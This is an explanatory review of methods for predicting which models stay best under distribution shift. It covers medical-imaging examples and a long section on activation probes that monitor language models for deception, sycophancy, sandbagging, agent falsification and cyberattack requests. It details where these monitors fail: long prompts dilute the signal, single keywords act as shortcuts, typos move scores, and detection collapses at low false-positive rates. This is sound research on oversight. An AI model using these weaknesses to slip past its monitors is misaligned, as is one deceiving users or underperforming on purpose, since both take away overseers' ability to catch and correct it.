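A stress test only works for shortcuts that the developer suspects and knows how to alter. A developer can easily black out the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but Zech and colleagues found that most other regions of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

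### Worst-case reweighting

Subbaswamy and colleagues search for subgroups instead of choosing them. The user specifies which variables might change, which must keep their distribution, and a share of the data, such as half. The method then searches the held-out data for the subset of that size on which the model has the highest average loss, without changing the distribution of the fixed variables.

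Suppose a fifth of patients in every age group get a blood test, and a model is wrong about 10% of the tested patients and 4% of the others, for an overall error rate of 5.2%. If the user fixes age and lets testing vary, the worst half of the sample includes all the tested patients, who make up 40% of that half, and its error rate is 6.4%. In the worst fifth, every patient has had the test and the error rate is 10%. Because age is fixed, the method can't just pick the oldest patients. When there are many variables, the method trains a second model to predict the loss, selects the cases with the highest predicted loss, and uses their actual losses to correct the estimate.

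Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model trained on emergency visits to one hospital, which ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. In the worst 39% of the first hospital's data, the testing rate was also 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy there was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the match is partly luck, because the method estimates the worst result for a shift of a given size, and the model could easily do better at a real hospital.

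They also compared this model with one trained to be stable when testing habits change. The second model was significantly more accurate when each was tested on its own worst 10% or less of cases. But they checked only the first model at the second hospital, so that check doesn't show that worst-case results rank models correctly.

The method is also designed for average losses, and the experiment measured accuracy. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so accuracy depended almost entirely on the other patients. The part of the data with the highest loss need not be the part with the lowest AUC. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that reweighting can't represent events that never occur in the source data, and that estimates for a very small worst share of the data need a large data set and may be too optimistic.

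### The STAMP score

The STAMP score, which Mahbub and Biswas tested on 44 chest X-ray models, also needs only source data. It assumes that a robust model gives similar outputs for two images of the same patient and different outputs for different patients. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw 2,000 pairs of X-rays that show the same patient at most three visits apart, and 2,000 pairs that show different patients.
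2. Run the model on every image to get 14 probabilities, one for each diagnosis.
3. For each pair, add up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Call the average SV for the same-patient pairs and AV for the different-patient pairs.
4. Calculate STAMP = 1 − SV/AV. (The paper adds a tiny constant to AV to avoid division by zero.)

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has an SV of 0.0048 and an AV of 0.0218, which gives it a score of 0.78. The model built on CLIP has a lower SV, 0.0024, but scores only 0.63 because its AV is also much lower, at 0.0064. Its outputs are steadier for the same patient mainly because they vary little overall. Stability alone is a poor predictor of robustness. In a test of 40 models on VinDr, the Vietnamese collection, the rank correlation with shifted AUC was −0.19 for low SV, 0.64 for high AV, and 0.89 for the full score.

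Mahbub and Biswas averaged the rank correlations over all four outside collections and compared STAMP with other measures.

| Measure | Extra data needed | Average rank correlation with shifted AUC | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out AUC | None | 0.727 | 44 |
| STAMP | Pairs of source images, no labels | 0.715 | 44 |
| STAMP with rotated copies as the stable pairs | None | 0.709 | 31 |
| Stability when images are altered in several ways | None | 0.344 | 40 |
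| ATC (based on confidence) | Unlabelled target images | 0.380 | 44 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled target images, many models | 0.320 | 44 |

STAMP predicted robustness almost as well as the held-out AUC, without using labels. It was slightly worse on three collections and slightly better on RSNA, the pneumonia collection, where both did badly. A version of STAMP restricted to pneumonia did much better on RSNA, but Mahbub and Biswas used a held-out AUC averaged over 14 diagnoses, and a fair comparison would need one for pneumonia alone.

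A measure that predicts robustness no better than held-out AUC can still improve predictions when combined with it. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third. On VinDr, the partial correlation between STAMP and shifted AUC was 0.545 after controlling for held-out AUC, and 0.536 after also controlling for the number of parameters. These figures imply that held-out AUC alone accounts for about 74% of the variation in the models' ranks on VinDr, and that the two measures together account for about 82%.

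That is a useful gain, but its size is uncertain. Mahbub and Biswas also correlated STAMP with how far each model lay above or below the line on VinDr, and their paper gives the result as 0.411 in one place and 0.702 in another. Every model trained fully on X-rays also scored higher on STAMP than the five self-supervised image models with frozen weights. Some of STAMP's extra information is therefore about how a model was trained, which a developer already knows, but not all of it is, because the correlation was still 0.820 among the 31 fully trained models.

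STAMP misplaced one variant of ResNet-50 by 21 ranks on VinDr, because the model was unusually stable on the source hospital's repeat X-rays but not on the Vietnamese images. It misplaced two other models by 20 ranks, apparently because they gave very extreme probabilities. Mahbub and Biswas also expected outputs to vary least between altered copies of one image, more between X-rays of the same patient with the same diagnosis, more between X-rays of the same patient with a changed diagnosis, and most between different patients. Only 13 of 35 models followed this order. Outputs often varied less when the diagnosis had changed than when it had not, which casts some doubt on the explanation of why STAMP works.

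A model can also score well by relying on a shortcut that rarely changes between images of the same patient. If a model's output depended only on the hospital, two X-rays of the same patient would usually get the same output, so SV would be close to 0 and STAMP close to 1. In the pneumonia study, a high score for relying on the hospital would have been misleading.

STAMP looks stronger on everyday photographs. Across 27 ImageNet models, its rank correlation with accuracy under shift was between 0.905 and 0.984 on five shifts. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from families with different incomes, the correlation was 0.940, compared with 0.902 for held-out accuracy. But this version of STAMP needs labels, because each stable pair is two photographs from the same class. The comparison is also with held-out accuracy, not AUC.

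### Reweighting the held-out cases

A hospital usually has records of its patients long before it knows which of them will develop a disease. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows how to use such unlabelled records to estimate a model's performance at that hospital, by giving more weight to the labelled source patients who resemble the hospital's own.

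The ideal weight for a patient is the frequency of such patients in the target data divided by their frequency in the source data. These frequencies are hard to estimate directly when there are many inputs, so the developer can instead train a second classifier to tell source patients from target patients. If the classifier gives a source patient a probability q of coming from the target data, the patient's weight is q/(1 − q). A patient with q = 0.75 gets a weight of 3, and one with q = 0.2 gets 0.25.

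Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, apply these weights to the AUC:

reweighted AUC = Σ w(xᵢ)w(xⱼ)1[sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σ w(xᵢ)w(xⱼ).

Both sums run over every pair of a positive case i and a negative case j in the labelled source data. Case i has score sᵢ, and 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] is 1 if the positive case scores higher and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the ordinary AUC. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the result, so the relative sizes of the two samples don't matter.

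In this example, the ratio of older to younger patients is three times as high in the target data as in the source data. Model K has the scores from the six-case example at the beginning.

| Case | Weight | Score from model K | Score from model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, younger | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Positive, younger | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Positive, older | 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Negative, older | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
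| Negative, younger | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Negative, younger | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

K gets one of the nine pairs wrong and L gets two wrong, so their held-out AUCs are 0.889 and 0.778. The weights of all nine pairs sum to 25. K misranks the two older patients, a pair with weight 3 × 3 = 9, so its reweighted AUC is 16/25, or 0.64. L's two mistakes are between younger patients and have a weight of 1 each, so its reweighted AUC is 23/25, or 0.92, and it now ranks above K.

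This reweighting is only correct under covariate shift, because it uses the labels of older source patients in place of the missing labels of older target patients. If the new hospital treats its older patients better, so that fewer of them fall ill at the same level of risk factors, the weights won't reflect that. Under pure label shift, reweighting makes the estimate worse. Suppose a yes-or-no test flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and positives fall from half of all cases to a fifth. The AUC stays at 0.80, but weights based on the test result would give an estimate of 0.77. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the target ROC curve from unlabelled data under a different assumption about what has changed, but any method without target labels needs some such assumption.

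The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the target data could have appeared in the source data. If the new hospital treats children and the old one never did, no weighting can make up for their absence. Overlap is especially doubtful for images. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost every time, so nearly all source images would get weights close to zero, and the result would depend on the few that the network could not confidently classify.

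Even with some overlap, large weights reduce the effective sample size. If 10 of 200 positives have a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only (Σw)²/Σw², or about 36 equally weighted positives. The weights may also be wrong. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that the reweighted estimate can be poor when the model used to compute the weights is poor.

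Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The labelled cases came from two large screening trials. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the entry criteria of one of the trials, represented by 219 people from a national health survey. The AUC was 0.700 without weights and 0.680 with them, a difference not much larger than the standard errors. But at a fixed threshold, weighting raised the estimated share of cancers caught from 61% to 83% and the estimated false positive rate from 33% to 60%. Nobody could check these estimates because the survey sample had no cancer outcomes. In simulations the reweighted estimates were nearly unbiased, but the simulated data met both assumptions.

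A reweighted AUC could therefore be a better guide than the held-out AUC for a model with a few well-understood inputs, such as age and smoking history. Steingrimsson and colleagues argued in 2021 that developers who don't reweight are likely to choose a worse model for the target population. Their argument is based on theory rather than on tests of many real models after real shifts.

### Confidence and agreement

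Other methods use a model's outputs on unlabelled target data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) starts with a model's accuracy on held-out data, say 90%, and finds the confidence level that 90% of held-out cases exceed. If only 75% of target cases exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Difference of confidences, a simpler method, uses the drop in a model's average confidence between held-out and target data, say from 92% to 85%, to estimate how much accuracy has fallen.

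Both methods assume that a model becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes. Yu and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. In the training set of CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, most of the blond people are women. Models trained on it tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

A third method uses how often two models give the same answer, which a developer can measure without labels. The developer can compare this agreement on source data with agreement on target data for many pairs of models, fit a line, and use it in place of the line for accuracy, which would require labels. The risk is that models that rely on the same shortcut will agree with one another and all be wrong.

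These three methods are among the ten that Yu and colleagues tested in *ODP-Bench*. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Target data | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 |
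| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 |
| Average of all 29 data sets | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The methods did well on artificially corrupted data and rebuilt test sets, where held-out accuracy already predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly. They did worst on Camelyon17 and on subgroups where a shortcut fails, where developers most need help. On CheXpert, a developer who trusted agreement would have tended to choose the worse models. Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on single classes of another data set, which are subgroups without a strong shortcut. The failures disappeared there, so shortcuts seem to be their main cause.

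The benchmark is limited as evidence about the AUC because it tests predictions of accuracy, and its last two targets contain only one class, so no AUC exists for them. It also doesn't show how held-out accuracy would have ranked the same models, so ATC's correlation of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 doesn't mean that it beat held-out accuracy. The chest X-ray study compared ATC and agreement directly with the held-out AUC, and both did far worse. That test was somewhat unfair to them, since they were designed to predict accuracy.

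### A few labelled target cases

A developer who can label some target cases can measure the AUC under shift directly. The number of labeled cases needed to compare models depends on how similar the models are, because a paired test cancels the errors they share.

Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 on the target data, and their scores are normally distributed in each class with equal spread. The table shows how many positives, with an equal number of negatives, a developer needs for a paired test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

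| Correlation between the two models' scores within each class | Correlation between the errors in their AUCs | Positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 920 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 530 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 230 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 120 |

A correlation of 0.8 seems reasonable for two good models that use the same inputs, so the developer would need about 460 labelled cases. Labelling gets more expensive if positives are rare. At 1% positives, a random sample would need about 11,600 cases, and most of the work would go into confirming negatives.

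Choosing the better of two models takes much less data than showing that the difference between them is statistically significant. With 50 positives and 50 negatives and the same correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference in AUC is about 0.023. A true gap of 0.03 would rarely be significant, but the better model would still have the higher measured AUC about 90% of the time. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, that figure would be about 80%.

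### Which measures have beaten the held-out AUC

Labelled data from after a shift have the best record of predicting robustness. In the study by Wenzel and colleagues, even labelled data from a different shift predicted it better than held-out accuracy did, and labelled data from the target distribution should do better still.

None of the measures that use only source data has clearly beaten the held-out AUC. STAMP improves predictions when combined with it on one collection of X-rays, and beat held-out accuracy on one set of photographs, but both results come from the same preprint. Stress tests can separate models with identical held-out curves, as they did for F and G, but only if the developer has guessed the right shortcut. Of the methods that need unlabelled target data, the reweighted AUC has the strongest theoretical support but has almost never been tested at ranking real models.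 Confidence and agreement have been tried on many models, and are least reliable when shortcuts fail. For a developer choosing between two or three models, labelling a hundred target cases is probably a better use of time than calculating any of these scores.

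## Evidence from detectors that monitor language models

Companies that run language models often want to detect when a user asks for help with a cyberattack or when the model deceives someone. One detector that needs little compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Real examples of such behaviour are scarce, so developers usually train probes on constructed examples, compare the probes by held-out AUC and then run them on traffic that looks quite different. Few studies report enough results to show whether the best probe before this shift is also the best after it.

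As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best separate positive from negative examples. A simpler method, difference of means, uses the average activations of the positives minus those of the negatives as the weights. To combine many tokens into one score, the probe can use only the last token, average over all of them, or use attention, a weighted average trained to give more weight to the tokens that matter.

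### Five probes and three behaviours

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours.

- For deception, the model's instructions told it to be honest or deceptive, and the same true statement followed in both cases, cut off before its end. One new test set, AI Liar, also pairs identical answers with different instructions. For example, an assistant assures a customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the instructions reveal whether this is true. In the other, Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers have different wording.
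- For high-stakes requests, the training examples were single messages written by GPT-4o, such as a plea for help with a failing dam. The new data were 2,984 real conversations, most with several turns.
- For sycophancy, a professor stated a belief about a subject such as geography, and the assistant either agreed with a false claim or told the truth. The new data used the same template with arithmetic.

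The table gives the AUCs.

| Probe | Deception, held-out | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes, held-out | Real conversations | Sycophancy, held-out | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
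| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

Without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of probes and d is the difference between a probe's two ranks. On high-stakes requests, the probes that ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on held-out data ranked 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4 on the real conversations. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. For sycophancy they add up to 2, which gives 0.90. For deception, three probes tie for first, so each gets a rank of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between the ranks is then 0.78 for AI Liar and 0.11 for Roleplaying.

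The sycophancy probe that did best on held-out data also did best on arithmetic. The best high-stakes probe on held-out data came second under distribution shift, 0.019 behind the first. Three deception probes tied for best on held-out data, and they came first, third and fourth on Roleplaying. The deception probe that did worst on held-out data came second.

Five probes are too few to support strong conclusions, because a random ranking would give a correlation of at least 0.60 about 18% of the time and at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. The ranking changed less on the two test sets that kept the training format (AI Liar and arithmetic) than on the two that didn't, but four correlations from one language model can only suggest a pattern.

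The size of the drop is also hard to generalise from. Bajwa and Poesio note that a logistic-regression probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, and that an attention probe from another team scored about 0.96 on the real conversations. Both teams used a 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio think its size probably explains the higher scores. That seems doubtful for the attention probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), who developed it, report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that its average AUC over six data sets was 0.916 with the large model and 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in training data or method probably explain much of the 0.2 gap.

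### When every probe scores almost 1

An AUC of 1.000 doesn't show how far apart the two classes' scores are. Suppose the scores are normal with equal spread, and the class means are 6 standard deviations apart for one probe and 8 for another. The held-out deception test has only about 61 positives and 61 negatives, so both probes would almost always get 1.000. If a shift then cut both gaps to a quarter of their size, the AUCs would be 0.86 and 0.92.

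The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. Bajwa and Poesio calculated theirs by bootstrap. If the probe separates the original cases perfectly, it also separates every bootstrap sample perfectly, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00 however small the test set is.

More held-out cases of the same kind would help only if some were hard enough for the probes to get wrong. McKenzie and colleagues instead compared several types of probe on development sets from other sources, such as medical notes and real chats. Attention probes had the highest average AUC on these sets, above 0.95. On the final test sets, a closely related design that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores did slightly better. Attention was therefore nearly the best choice, but four of the six final test sets came from the same sources as the development sets, which made choosing easier.

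McKenzie and colleagues' results also show the ranking of detectors changing from one data set to another. They compared their probes with language models that they had prompted or fine-tuned to do the same job. Two of the data sets had no development portion. The probes beat every competitor except the largest model on one of these, a collection of deliberately provocative prompts, but lost to nearly all of them on the other, a set of texts about mental health. The researchers could not explain the second result.

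### Topic and format as shortcuts

Probe developers often combine public data sets, some made up mostly of attacks and others mostly of harmless prompts. If they split the combined data at random, a probe can get a high held-out AUC by recognising which data set each prompt came from, as the pneumonia network did by recognising the hospital.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 168,440 examples from 29 data sets. When they split the data randomly, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998. When they left a whole data set out of training and tested on it, the average AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. The results varied widely, mostly according to which data set they left out. A developer comparing these probes could learn more by leaving out each data set in turn than by testing on any number of randomly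 chosen held-out prompts, and would need no new labels.

Single words can act as shortcuts too. McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily, but their probe still classified a message about collecting a takeaway through an emergency exit as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe no longer classified the message that way.

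The sycophancy probes may have a similar weakness. An assistant repeats the user's belief whenever it agrees with a claim, whether the claim is true or false. To stop the probes from relying on agreement alone, Bajwa and Poesio included honest agreements, in which the assistant agrees with a true claim, as 29% of their negative examples. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a positive above the other 71% of negatives and tie it with the honest agreements, for an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The held-out AUCs were higher, at 0.93 to 0.98, so the probes had learned something more. On arithmetic, they scored 0.80 to 0.88. If the arithmetic examples contain a similar share of honest agreements, detecting agreement alone could account for most of that performance. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this.

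A low AUC after a shift could also mean that the activations no longer contain the needed information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this by training new probes on the target data, much as Nieboer and colleagues refitted their medical model.

| Target | AUC of the original probe | AUC of a probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 |
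| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.606 | 0.869 |

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) concludes that the information needed to detect deception was still present under distribution shift, but the original probe weighted it incorrectly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) discusses a measure of similarity between the original probe and one trained on target data. In earlier work on one language model, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC under distribution shift. But it requires enough labeled target data to train a second probe, and a developer with that data could measure the original probe's AUC directly.

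Training data on the right topic doesn't guarantee the best probe either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built for a particular type of deception were among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary logistic regression with probes that use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as many features, of which only a few are active at once. They hoped that these features, which often have a recognisable meaning, would make the probes more robust. Logistic regression did better on average, both under ordinary conditions and on eight data sets where the researchers had changed the language, names or other details. This supports the view that better models usually stay better, but the results are averaged over tasks, so they don't show that logistic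 regression stayed ahead on each one.

### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

The most realistic study is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of them on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code. The table shows four of the probes, each with a threshold chosen on validation data.

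| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The last three probes perform similarly on short attacks, and those results give no sign of how they will perform on long ones. A 1,000-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.1% of an average, so the scores from the surrounding code outweigh it. A maximum tends to rise with prompt length even without an attack, because more tokens give more chances of a high score by accident. If the scores of harmless tokens were independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2 and the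 highest of 900,000 about 4.8.

These are error rates at fixed thresholds, so they don't show how well each probe ranked the long prompts. The attention probe missed most attacks but raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks. Kramár and colleagues report AUCs only for other tasks, on a different language model and without a distribution shift. On those tasks, the plain attention probe had the highest median AUC, 0.983, and the windowed version had 0.979. A developer who chose by those AUCs would have picked the probe that missed 88% of long attacks, but this is only suggestive because the tasks and model were different.

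Choosing between copies of the same probe was also difficult. The team trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Averaged over ten types, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 compared with the median seed, little more than a third of the 0.021 reduction the best seed would have given.

### Detection at low false positive rates

A monitor that reads millions of messages needs a low false positive rate, and at low rates the probes perform much worse than their AUCs suggest. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe caught 94% of held-out high-stakes requests at a false positive rate of 1%. On the real conversations it caught 7%, even with a new threshold that restored the 1% rate. That was the best result of the five probes, although the attention probe did not have the highest AUC. The others caught between 2% and 6%, so its lead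 was of little practical use. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% at the same false positive rate, and the best language model they tested caught 55%.

Even a high AUC on the new data is not enough. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. If its scores were normal with equal spread, it would catch about 71% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 18.9%, and 56.8% at a rate of 2%. (The false positive rate counts single turns and the detection rate counts whole tasks, so the comparison with the formula is rough.)

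Ordinary typing mistakes can have a similar effect. David and colleagues added about three small errors to each prompt, most of them near the end, where the single token that their linear probe reads is located. The linear probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The detection rate of a probe that applied a small neural network to every token and averaged the results fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Which probe was more robust depended on where the typos were. When they instead put a typo in every second word, the linear probe lost 6.9 points and the other probe lost 16.8.

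These detection rates all depend on a suitable threshold, and updating the language model can make an existing threshold unsuitable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a study in which compressing the model reduced the share of prompts that an unchanged probe flagged.

The ranking of monitors can hold on new data even when none of them performs well enough to meet a set target. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents against a target of catching 80% of cases while keeping false positives below 5%. A monitor that included activations beat a baseline without them both on the original requests and on 762 requests unlike the earlier ones, where its AUC was 0.943 against 0.907. On the new requests, it caught 71% of cases and the baseline caught 62%, so choosing the better monitor helped, but neither met the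 target.
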